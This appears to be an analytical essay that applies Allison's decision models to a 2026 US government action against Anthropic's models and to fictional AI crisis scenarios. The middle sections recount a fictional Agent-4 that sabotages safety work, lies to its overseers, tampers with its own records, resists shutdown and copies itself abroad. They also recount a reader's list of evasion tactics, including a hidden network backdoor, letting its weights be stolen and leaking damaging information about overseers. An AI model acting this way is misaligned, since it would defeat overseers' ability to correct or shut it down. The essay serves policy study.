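Amazon had already reported the jailbreak to Anthropic, whose safeguards team would normally have handled it. Herrera and Nolan (*The week that changed AI*, 2026) were told that Jassy then mentioned it almost by accident during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials urged him to take it to Bessent. Cai and Haslett were told instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. In both accounts, the warning went to the Treasury secretary rather than to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation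 (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

Bessent was in charge of the response to Mythos largely because hackers might use it against banks, a good example of how someone's job shapes what they see as the problem. He could also get the matter in front of the President's chief of staff overnight, which a testing office couldn't do. CAISI would presumably have run tests first and might have concluded that the flaw was real but small, though nobody can check this. In Allison's terms, the issue entered through an action channel (the route that determines who takes part) that favored a fast political decision over a slow technical one.

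The call alone doesn't explain the order, because at least five other companies also contacted senior officials and some officials already wanted controls. Herrera and Nolan summarize a Washington Post report that the NSA was urging emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos. Anthropic then disclosed that it had added about 50 more but took several days to name them, and during that delay the administration began to consider export controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identifies the company as SK Telecom, citing Wired. SK Telecom denies any such ties, and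 Anthropic revoked its access at the government's request.

This account calls for some care because the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, and a story about earlier grievances draws some attention away from Amazon's call. The Post disclosed the connection, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* emphasizes it. But other outlets had separately heard about the worry over China. The White House also told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the Korean firm without any such threat.

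The order may not have grown out of the Pentagon quarrel, although Hegseth publicly celebrated it and said it proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out. He doesn't appear in the published accounts of the June 12 decision. Two of the people who do, Bessent and Wiles, had met Amodei in April and had worked to repair relations with the company. Sacks and a White House official both said that the earlier dispute had nothing to do with the order, but this is weaker evidence because they would probably have said so in any case.

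This suggests instead that Anthropic lost the confidence of the people who had been most willing to work with it. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," an administration official told Axios, adding that those people now had doubts. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026) quotes a person close to the administration as saying that a series of events had led the White House to decide it couldn't trust Anthropic with its most advanced technology. The company's attitude on June 12 apparently made things worse. Sacks says that Amodei refused to fix the flaw, which a source close to Anthropic denies. Both sides agree that the company thought the danger was small and told officials so.

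Krasner would point out that Lutnick, according to a US official, was acting on Trump's orders, and that Trump could have dismissed or ignored every other official involved. Both points make the June 12 decision look less like a compromise than the blockade of Cuba does. But Krasner also accepted that a hurried President may have to choose from the options that advisers bring. By Friday, the NSA had already been promoting export controls, and officials had reportedly used them as a threat. The published accounts don't reveal what other options anyone offered Trump.

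Overall, Model III best explains the timing. A Model I analyst can reasonably reply that distrust is also evidence, and that a careful government should worry more about a flaw in a product whose maker has just been slow to name its customers. But the analyst can make that reply only after learning which officials distrusted Anthropic and why.

### The price of coming back

Taking the models offline took one day, but bringing Fable 5 back took almost three weeks. Until Friday evening, the models would stay online if the two sides failed to agree. The order meant that they would stay offline instead. Anthropic had recently filed to go public, and every day offline helped its competitors.

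The government needed Anthropic too, since only the company's engineers could change the safeguards. Allied leaders were unhappy, and a long ban could have shaken confidence in American AI companies. By June 16 the first talks had ended without a result. Anthropic said that the flaw was minor and that no company could make a model impossible to jailbreak. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan mention, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass.

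Neither side got this. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more innocent requests from programmers. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. In exchange, the government lifted the controls. But Lutnick reserved the right to change his mind in the June 26 letter that began the models' return, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

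Part of this package makes sense as the choice of a single actor. Approved organizations got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5, which is sensible if the main worry was who would use the models. A rational government might also use its temporary advantage to get early access and free computing power, even though neither would fix the jailbreak. Anthropic says some of these commitments only continued existing work, so the government may have won less than it appears.

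The process looks much more like bargaining. The NSA, CAISI, Cairncross's office, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer took part in the technical talks. One source told Axios that this was far more agencies than anyone would expect for a single technical issue. Anthropic hoped to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough, according to a US official. After further work, the agency heads gradually gave their approval.

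A process like this is slow even when everyone is reasonable. If five agencies must all approve a repair, and each has an independent 80% chance of accepting the first version, the chance that all five accept it is only about 33%. The action on June 12 had required only an order from the President.

Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." This appears to conflict with the official's claim that CAISI had rejected the first repairs. The researchers may have thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this particular gap closed. CAISI's leaders may also have applied a stricter standard than its testers did, or each side may have told reporters the part that supported its position.

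The people involved in the negotiations also changed. Tom Brown, a technical co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the models' behavior in detail with government specialists and spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Lutnick addressed the final letter to Brown rather than to Amodei. Under Model III, a change of negotiators can alter the outcome, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking had said in mid-June that the solution might simply be a better attitude from the company. But one of Axios' sources insists that Amodei never stepped aside, and the safeguards also improved during the same weeks, so it is impossible to tell how much Brown's presence mattered.

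The terms of the return were probably a resultant. They combined a repair for one narrow flaw, a set of promises about future models and a threat to reimpose the controls, and it is hard to imagine anyone proposing that exact combination on June 12. No public record shows which agency asked for what. The four House members had asked Lutnick who in the administration would decide whether to restore access. According to Axios, the decision rested with a group of agency heads, though no published rule required their approval.

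## Which model AI scenarios assume

AI crisis scenarios are step-by-step accounts of how a crisis might unfold. Scenario writers invent the memos, meetings and votes, so they can include details that the public record leaves out in real cases. Those details depend on how the writers think companies and governments make decisions, even if they don't know Allison's work.

Four questions help to identify which of Allison's models a scenario assumes:

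- Does one actor decide, or do several people with different aims? A single decider points to Model I and a divided group to Model III.
- Where do the options come from? In Model I, the actor considers whatever might work. Under Model II, organizations offer plans they have already prepared, and under Model III, people put forward the options that suit them.
- Is the outcome somebody's first choice or a compromise? A compromise that nobody proposed at the start is a sign of Model III.
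- Do people carry out the order as given? Model I takes this for granted, whereas Model II predicts delays and distortions, especially when the task is new.

The answers needn't all point to the same model. A writer might describe a rational president whose order an agency then garbles. It also matters whether a detail affects the plot. If executives argue at length but then do what any sensible leader would have done with the same evidence, the story still relies on Model I.

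### The case against Agent-4

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. It is probably the best-known AI scenario, and Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read it.

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times faster. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it plans to design a successor that will serve it instead of the company. Readers know this, but OpenBrain's staff have only indirect evidence.

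An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when testers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes, tools for reading a model's internal activity, suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Staff have also deliberately trained other models to be misaligned, and these experiments suggest the company's methods wouldn't reliably detect or remove misalignment.

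The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, but there is a reasonable case for continuing to use Agent-4. The probes often give false alarms, and the experiments show only what would happen if Agent-4 were misaligned. Even if it is, Agent-3 is watching it inside secure data centers. DeepCent is also only two months behind.

### The Oversight Committee votes

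A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, so it amends an existing contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down after intense employee protests.

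The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

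Readers then choose between two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain changes the written rules for its models and does a little retraining, which makes the warning signs disappear without fixing the problem. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to it. AI systems then take over and, in 2030, kill nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory its copies use to exchange thoughts, so they have to write to each other in English. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4. The copies can no longer agree on a story, and their contradictions finally persuade OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. The company returns to older models and builds safer ones, and humans remain in control.

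### Bargaining or a fork in the story?

The committee of ten in *AI 2027* resembles Model III in having rival factions. Six members vote to continue in one ending and four in the other. The scenario doesn't identify the two members whose votes change, though they would be the most important people in a bargaining account. It also doesn't specify how many of the ten work for the government.

The slowdown ending attributes the vote to public pressure and to the members' own fears of misalignment. But the public backlash happens before the story divides, so it is equally strong in both endings. The memo and DeepCent's position are also the same in both. Nothing before the vote explains why the members are more frightened in one ending than in the other.

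Readers also don't learn what happens if the committee splits 5–5. If a tie leaves Agent-4 running, as it already is, then slowing down takes at least six votes. If each member is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the chance of a tie is about 25%, and the chance of at least six votes to slow down is only about 38%. A member who cared about the result would have fought over the tie rule before the vote.

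Kokotajlo and colleagues include two facts that could help explain the vote, but never connect them to it. In May, new security clearances lead OpenBrain to sideline or fire some staff who sympathize with AI safety, for fear that they will leak. At the start of 2027, the small group inside OpenBrain that knows what its best model can do includes 140 people who work on making models more capable and 10 who work on alignment. Under Model III, both facts should affect what the committee hears in October.

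*AI 2027* gives a better account of where the options come from, and this account is close to Model II. In August, the White House prepares plans in case America's lead is threatened. One plan would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry, to transfer other companies' data centers to OpenBrain. Another is for missile strikes on Chinese data centers. Diplomats also consider a treaty, but officials like this less. When the committee meets in October, the two alternatives people mention are sabotage and a treaty. In the slowdown ending, the government carries out a version of the data center plan in November, and OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

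In August, officials and the company also agree on an emergency shutdown system for any data center where somebody detects something suspicious. The system plays no part in the October decision, although the company has found much that is suspicious by then. This could be realism, since organizations often fail to use their plans, or it could be an oversight in the scenario.

Both outcomes look like compromises. The race ending is close to the chief executive's plan, and his pretense of neutrality is the sort of tactic a Model III analyst would look for. The slowdown ending is a better example of a resultant. The safety team wants to stop Agent-4 and the team's opponents want to carry on, but the company keeps Agent-4 running with its shared memory locked, which neither side had proposed. *AI 2027* explains that the faction in favor of speed "is still strong."

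The slowdown ending is least realistic in how easily OpenBrain carries out the order. The losing side apparently obeys, and the company isolates half a million copies of Agent-4 without reported difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to shut down a single research model and missed one version. OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 far more than OpenAI depended on that model, so locking Agent-4's memory should have been harder.

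On balance, the committee serves more as a fork in the story than as a place for bargaining, although some bargaining occurs before and after it votes. The authors explain that they wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, then went back to the same point and asked what would most likely lead to humans staying in control. The second vote exists to produce that ending, which they admit was harder to write. Two endings and two close votes therefore don't show that the authors thought the chances were even.

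They also don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better of the two choices. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a deal among the major powers. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare.

*AI 2027* also describes internal politics outside the committee. In February 2027 a staffer gives the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalizing OpenBrain. He settles for stricter security, a choice *AI 2027* attributes to his advisers, technology executives who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." Different advisers might well have led to a different decision, which is the kind of prediction Model III makes. In the slowdown ending, the heads of rival companies accept the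 loss of their projects in return for concessions, including a place in the combined company. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, who distrust one another so much that each can read the others' conversations with the AI.

Real companies also divide over how fast to go. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI after rapid progress that included the release of GPT-6 Astra. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. In *AI 2027*, the worried people are researchers, and the chief executive quietly works against them. That split is plausible, but a simple version of Model III would also predict it from their jobs, and the evidence for such predictions is weak.

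### Would Agent-4 have let them do it?

Some readers raised a more basic objection to the slowdown ending, asking why Agent-4 would do nothing while OpenBrain locked its memory. Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, so it could presumably read the messages about its own misalignment.

One of the authors called this a good objection and offered several answers. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much worse at company politics. The committee might decide out of its sight and lock the memory before it could react. Escaping or hacking the data centers earlier would have been very risky for it. The author also said that if Agent-4 could have talked its way out of trouble, that is roughly what happens in the race ending, so the objection may just mean that the slowdown ending is less likely.

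A reader replied that locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of security. The reader added that doing nothing was also dangerous for Agent-4, and that it had safer options than an open escape, such as planting a hidden way back into the network, letting a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaking damaging information about the committee members who wanted to stop it. The author conceded that these options were plausible, though perhaps not low-risk, and said the objection was the best the team had received.

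The reader seems to have the stronger argument. An order that depends on secrecy needs people who can plan and carry it out without the usual tools, and *AI 2027* doesn't describe who they are. A Model II analyst would ask about them first, because an organization that has handed its security to an AI system may no longer have routines for acting without that system.

### Three companies and one President

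Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a sequel of sorts to *AI 2027*, takes up this objection and changes two of the original's main assumptions. Two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 also fights back. It expects that OpenBrain may shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, one of the strategies the reader had suggested.

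In Veld's story, executives at each company argue about whether to release their newest agents. Some want more time to fix problems and would rather keep the computing power for research, while others say the company needs the revenue to keep growing. Those who favor release win at all the companies at about the same time, which suggests that competition decides the question and that the boardroom arguments make little difference, as in Model I.

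After one of NeuroMorph's models contributes to the deaths of four hospital patients, the company immediately takes it off the market and raises the share of computing power it spends on safety from 4% to 9%. NeuroMorph later merges with Elaris. Its shareholders get 40% of the combined company, its chief executive becomes president, and everyone accepts Elaris's model as the flagship. Veld doesn't describe any resistance from the NeuroMorph researchers whose model wasn't chosen. Leaving out such internal conflict is also a weakness of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

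The decision about Agent-4 is even simpler. The President orders Agent-4 and its main competitor, Elara-3, to test each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy. Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, so the results are ambiguous. According to the official report, more training probably won't fix either model if it is misaligned. This rules out retraining, so the choice is between carrying on and shutting down the country's best AI.

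The scenario describes federal leaders as "conflicted" but doesn't identify the people or offices that disagree, or any votes. The White House then decides it can't allow an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned. The President orders OpenBrain to end every running copy of Agent-4, and the company complies. Elara-3 continues under strict controls, a sensible distinction that any careful single actor might draw.

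If the stated reason means that the President would stop Agent-4 at a threshold of 50%, the earlier formula for a rational lab, with rivals left out, implies that he considers a shutdown half as bad as the catastrophe it prevents. Many people would set the threshold far lower when the catastrophe is an AI takeover. A Model III writer might explain the high threshold by describing officials who feared losing to China. Veld mentions that fear, but as a consideration for the government as a whole.

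Carrying out the order doesn't solve the problem, because Agent-4 has already reached China. DeepCent later freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has hidden others in data centers around the world. Unlike the failures that interested Allison, this one happens even though the people at OpenBrain obey the President. The order fails because the AI system acted first.

The two scenarios compare as follows:

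| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Veld's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides?** | A divided committee of ten | The same committee | The President |
| **Where do the options come from?** | The safety team, its opponents and the chief executive | The same people, and later the government's August plans | Official tests of both models |
| **First choice or compromise?** | Close to the chief executive's compromise plan | A compromise that neither side proposed | The White House's own choice |
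| **Is the order carried out?** | Yes, but the safety fixes are superficial | Yes, with little difficulty | Yes, but too late |
| **Closest model** | Model III in outline | Model III in outline, with some Model II | Model I |

### When the evidence is a failed escape

In a 2024 essay, Redwood Research chief executive Buck Shlegeris asked whether catching an AI trying to escape would persuade its developers to stop. Scenario writers can avoid this question by making the AI too careful to get caught. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, a fictional AI hides its plans from the company that built it, so the company's leaders never face a clear choice about a known danger. Such a story can be a good warning about AI, but readers can't learn much from it about crisis decisions.

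In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders shut down Agent-4 only after catching it in contradictory lies about research it was hiding from them. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a note that this is enough evidence for the leaders, and would be far more than enough for most people. They don't say whether the leaders are stubborn because they want to win the race, have already defended Agent-4 in public, or find the safety team unconvincing. The reason matters because better evidence might persuade leaders who are honestly unconvinced, but would be less likely to persuade leaders who have staked their careers on the model.

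After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down the research model that did most of the damage, but it released Astra, a model from the same family, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in. Evidence of this kind can therefore make a developer stop using one model without delaying its other releases for long. Neither ending of *AI 2027* closely resembles OpenAI's response.

### When people play the roles

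Having people play the decision-makers can make invented decisions more realistic. In a tabletop exercise, each player takes a role, such as the President or the head of a company, and organizers describe how events develop after each move.

Kokotajlo and colleagues ran such exercises while writing *AI 2027*, and say these forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are in discussions of AI strategy. A player acting as the government has to choose a specific action, which is useful because it is easy to write that "the government responds" without saying how.

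The same exercises came up in the argument about Agent-4. The author who answered the objection said that none of the reader's suggested strategies had happened in the team's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. That caution is sensible. A game can show that at least one person in a role can think of a move, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody in that role would, particularly when the role is an AI system supposed to be smarter than everyone at the table.

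RAND's exercises came closer to Model III because the players represented the interests of different cabinet-level positions. A writer working alone could easily have missed the exercises' main finding, that the response depends on whom officials blame. But the players were only advising a President, didn't have to deal with one another afterward, and had no careers at risk.

A game's rules can determine which of Allison's models it will support. If one player controls a whole company, that company is a unitary actor, even in an otherwise complicated game, and players will see conflict only between companies. If the chief executive, the head of safety and the head of product are separate players, they can bargain. An organizer who wants to include Model II would also have to let orders go wrong, for example by rolling dice to decide whether a shutdown reaches every copy of an AI model.

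Like the experiments on students, a game played by AI safety researchers may be weak evidence of what executives would choose, but it may still show the direction in which a change shifts decisions. An organizer could give every group the same evidence against Agent-4 and vary only the tie rule, so that a tied vote lets Agent-4 continue in half of the games and stops it in the other half. If the second set of groups stopped Agent-4 more often, the tie rule would be the likely cause.

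Detecting a difference between two rules takes many more games than organizers usually run. Suppose groups stop the AI 40% of the time under one rule and 60% under the other. An organizer would need roughly 95 games with each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. RAND ran four exercises. If groups stop the AI half the time, all the groups in a set of four would still choose to stop it about 6% of the time. A few games are good for finding options and misunderstandings, but they can't establish how often people would choose each option.

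### The defense of simple decision-makers

Scenario writers have good reasons to simplify the human decision-makers. Most readers want to know what the AI might do and whether anyone could stop it, and they would soon give up on a story about many officials and their disputes. Veld gives a more scientific reason, which is that changing too many assumptions at once would make it hard to tell which one had produced a different ending. Veld therefore kept the timing of *AI 2027* and concentrated on two main changes. If a writer also changed how the committee works, the effects of those changes would be harder to separate.

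Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has defended its focus on a single American company in a passage quoted in Gatlen's long response to the scenario. Alexander argues that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that AI progress will become so fast that a small lead in time turns into a large gap in ability. If so, the other companies soon stop mattering, and the scenario loses little by leaving them out.

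Gatlen replies that this is inconsistent, because DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain throughout the story while companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind hardly appear. Large technology companies also have enough political influence that a President might not dare to favor one or merge them all. This is a bargaining objection, and later events have supported part of it. Several American companies were close competitors in 2026, as Veld also assumed, and at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials before the order against Anthropic.

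*AI 2027* also argues explicitly for treating the AI, Agent-4, as a united actor. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they write "Agent-4 did this" because its copies are much more alike than the members of any human organization and have far fewer factions. The argument is reasonable within the story, and the slowdown ending depends on it. Once the company locks the shared memory, the copies can't coordinate, and the researchers catch them out one at a time. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore recognize that an actor's unity matters, and they treat human organizations as more divided than Agent-4.

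The defense works best for stories in which no human decision would change the ending. If an AI system will deceive or outmaneuver any possible committee, there is little point in describing who sits on it. In *AI 2027*, however, two committee votes separate human extinction from continued human control, so a reader who accepts the rest of the scenario has good reason to ask what could change those votes.

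Readability doesn't fully explain why *AI 2027* omits details about the members of its Oversight Committee, because the scenario puts most of its technical detail in notes and boxes that readers can skip. One box explains how Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in less than two hours by taking about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers. A box of the same length could have listed the committee's ten members, who appointed them, what each knew about Agent-4, and which two were undecided the night before the vote.

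## What changes when the decision is bargained

Details about who sits on a committee like the one in *AI 2027* matter only if they can affect what it decides. In the invented example below, changing the voting rule changes the decision from no pause to a 12-week pause, with the same people and evidence.

### Five executives and one suspect model

An AI company suspects that its newest model is misaligned, and the chief executive has left the response to five colleagues. They disagree only about how long to keep the model switched off. The head of product wants no pause, the finance chief wants 1 week, the chief scientist 3, the head of security 6 and the head of safety 12. (The titles only make the example easier to follow, since real titles are a poor guide to what senior people want.)

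Suppose they vote every week on whether to keep the model off for another week, and each of them votes yes until his or her preferred time is up. The result depends on how many votes that takes:

| Votes needed to keep the model off | Length of the pause |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 (stopping needs everyone's consent) | 0 weeks |
| 4 of 5 | 1 week |
| 3 of 5 (simple majority) | 3 weeks |
| 2 of 5 | 6 weeks |
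| 1 of 5 (restarting needs everyone's consent) | 12 weeks |

Under simple majority rule, the pause lasts the median of the five preferred lengths. If stopping requires everyone's consent, the head of product can prevent any pause. If restarting requires everyone's consent, the head of safety can keep the model off for 12 weeks. An outsider who judged how worried the company was by the length of the pause could reach five different conclusions, depending on the decision rule, even if the five people's preferences stayed the same.

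A new test result might persuade the head of product to accept 2 weeks instead of none, or the chief scientist to ask for 8 weeks instead of 3.

| | Before the test | Head of product moves from 0 to 2 | Chief scientist moves from 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple majority** | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| **Stopping needs everyone's consent** | 0 weeks | 1 week | 0 weeks |
| **Restarting needs everyone's consent** | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |

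Under majority rule, the company's decision does not change when its most reluctant executive becomes worried. The chief scientist has a strong influence on the length of the pause, but only up to 6 weeks, because a longer pause would also need the head of security's vote.

A single decision-maker using the earlier formula for a rational lab stops the model once the estimated chance of catastrophe passes 1%, assuming no dangerous rival, a loss of 1,000 from a catastrophe and a loss of 10 from a pause. Evidence that raises the estimate from 0.5% to 0.9% does not change the decision, but evidence that raises it to 1.1% does. Only the strength of the evidence matters here, whereas with the five executives it also matters whom the evidence persuades.

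The contrast between the two models has limits. Under majority rule, the committee at first acts as if the chief scientist were deciding alone, so a Model I analyst who had studied the chief scientist would predict it well. The prediction fails after the second test result, when the chief scientist wants an 8-week pause and the company pauses for 6. Bargaining changes how a company responds to evidence only when the evidence changes people's preferences by different amounts. If a result added 2 weeks to everybody's preference, the pause would grow by 2 weeks under every rule.

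### What the example assumes

The economist Duncan Black proved the majority result in 1948. It requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favorite length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it in either direction. Vlek adds in *Duncan Black* that the committee in Black's setup compares every proposal with every other and adopts the one that can beat them all. The three executives in the earlier example did not all have single-peaked preferences, because the head of product preferred both extremes to the middle option, and each option lost a majority vote to another.

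The example also assumes that people vote sincerely. Majority rule gives them little reason not to, since the median would still be 3 weeks if the head of safety demanded 20. But many groups split the difference instead of voting. The average of the five preferences is 4.4 weeks, and a demand for 20 weeks would raise it to 6. The head of product can't respond by asking for less than zero, so averaging favors people with more room to exaggerate.

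The third assumption is that the executives disagree about only one thing. If they also disagree about which teams may keep using the model, there may be no proposal that beats all the others. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found a partial remedy: if opinions are suitably spread out, no proposal can win 64% of the votes against the average voter's first choice. Five people are too few for the result to apply directly, but it suggests that a settlement is harder to overturn if changing it takes four votes instead of three.

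### Who makes the offer

Everyone in the example can propose any length. In many real meetings, one person brings a plan and the others can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, using school budgets. In Oregon, local voters had to approve any budget above an amount based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal showed that an official who wants a large budget can get voters to approve more when this fallback amount is worse for them.

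The same thing can happen to the five executives. Suppose the model stays on unless a majority accepts the head of safety's plan, and each executive prefers the plan whose pause is closest to his or her ideal length. The chief scientist, who wants 3 weeks, finds 6 weeks no worse than none, so the head of safety can propose 6 weeks and win with the votes of the chief scientist and the head of security. If the company's rules imposed an automatic pause of 2 weeks, the chief scientist would accept at most 4, and the head of safety would get less.

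A severe default can also help executives who want a short pause. Suppose the rules switch the model off for 12 weeks unless a majority accepts the head of product's plan. The head of product can propose restarting at once, and the finance chief and the chief scientist will agree, because both prefer no pause to 12 weeks. If the default were 4 weeks, the shortest pause the head of product could get would be 2 weeks. Anyone designing an automatic halt should therefore also ask who will write the proposal to end it. The head of product has this advantage only as the sole person who can make proposals. If other executives can offer amendments, the pause should move back toward 3 weeks.

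The earlier result for restarting also changes when the executives look ahead. If the model is already off, perhaps because of an automatic halt, it stays off for 12 weeks. But if the executives must first vote by majority to switch it off, they know that the head of safety can then block the restart. So their choice is between 0 and 12 weeks, and three of them prefer 0. A strict rule about restarting, which looks cautious, can therefore prevent a pause from beginning.

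One solution is a pause that ends on a fixed date unless a majority renews it. Another is to choose a less efficient measure. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) models a group in which several people can each block both the start and the end of a measure, and a measure stays in place by default once adopted. They may agree more easily on a wasteful measure than on an efficient one, because even supporters of the wasteful one will want to end it when the emergency is over. At an AI company, the finance chief might refuse an open-ended pause but accept a rule that two engineers must approve everything the model does, because the rule is so expensive that nobody would defend it for long.

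### Partial measures

Bargaining should make partial measures more common, because people who want no pause and people who want a long one can often both accept something in between. But in the example, majority rule would produce no pause if three executives wanted none and two wanted 12 weeks. The rules that require everyone's consent also lead to one extreme or the other. A partial measure is more likely when the middle person has a moderate view, or when each side can give up something it cares about less.

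A partial measure is also weak evidence of bargaining, since a single careful person might choose one while waiting for a test. Anthropic's latest delay is an example. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on November 30 the company put off a release to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if "we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the delay covers the general release of new advanced models.

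Six weeks could be how long the engineers need, or a compromise between people who wanted different lengths. The coverage doesn't identify anyone who wanted a different length. It would be more useful to know who Amodei means by "we" and whether the model comes out in January if those people disagree.

### Where the warning arrives

The action channel, such as the earlier choice between a launch review and a security incident, can matter as much as the voting rule. The median pause is 1 week in a review with the head of product, the finance chief and the chief scientist, and 6 weeks in an incident team with the chief scientist, the head of security and the head of safety. An incident team will probably also meet sooner, so the researcher who decides where to send the warning affects both when the pause starts and how long it lasts.

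Bendor and Hammond thought Allison had neglected this effect of hierarchy. They cite Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 defense budget, in which he considered plans to replace the separate services with commands for all-out war, limited war and continental defense. The Air Force and the Navy would still have disagreed about whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea, but would have settled it inside one command. Other arguments, such as how to divide money between long-range bombers and aircraft for smaller wars, would have moved to a higher level. Similarly, if the heads of safety and product both report to one vice president, the chief executive may hear only what those three have agreed on.

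The argument for going ahead with a model can determine who at Anthropic has to approve the decision. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision about a model's risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. This extra step is sensible because the claim could excuse almost anything, but it also gives managers who want a quick decision a reason to argue that the model is safe in itself.

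GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version of the policy, describes the extra approval as necessary when a decision rests "partly" on such a comparison. The current policy requires it only when the comparison plays "a major role," so whoever judges what counts as major can decide whether the board gets a vote.

The route matters less when the evidence is too public to withhold. If another company announces that the model has broken into its servers, all five executives will hear the same day. A chief executive with many independent sources can also learn about a problem that a launch review has played down.

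### Using evidence to win

An executive who wants to win has a reason to look for evidence that will persuade the person whose agreement decides the outcome. Under majority rule, the head of safety should focus on the chief scientist and ignore the head of product, but if stopping requires everyone's consent, the head of safety should focus on the head of product instead.

People may also show only the test results that support their position. Suppose a harmless model sets off a false alarm in 5% of tests. Someone who runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one alarm to bring to the meeting. The head of product could instead bring only the clean results. The others can guard against this by agreeing on the tests in advance and asking for all the results.

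People who want the same thing can still disagree about how to get it. Bendor and Hammond draw on James Thompson and Arthur Tuden, who expected people in that position to persuade one another, and expected bargaining when people want different things. There is no reason to compromise if you can show your colleagues that they have the facts wrong. Bendor and Hammond suspect that much of the ExCom's debate was persuasion rather than bargaining. They find little sign of vote trading or leaks in Allison's account, and they note that the blockade was the option Kennedy and his closest associates favored.

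A good test can help show whether the executives disagree about the facts or have different aims. If their preferences converge from 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 weeks to 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6, they were probably disagreeing about the facts. If everyone moves by 2 weeks and the gaps remain, different aims are a better explanation.

This method is imperfect because people with the same aim can read the same facts differently. The political scientist Robert Jervis describes a 1958 experiment in which DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave executives from sales, accounting and production identical information about a company. When asked what would be best for the company as a whole, the executives gave answers that strongly reflected their own departments. So the gap between the heads of product and safety may persist in a good test even if both sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe.

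### Carrying out the agreement

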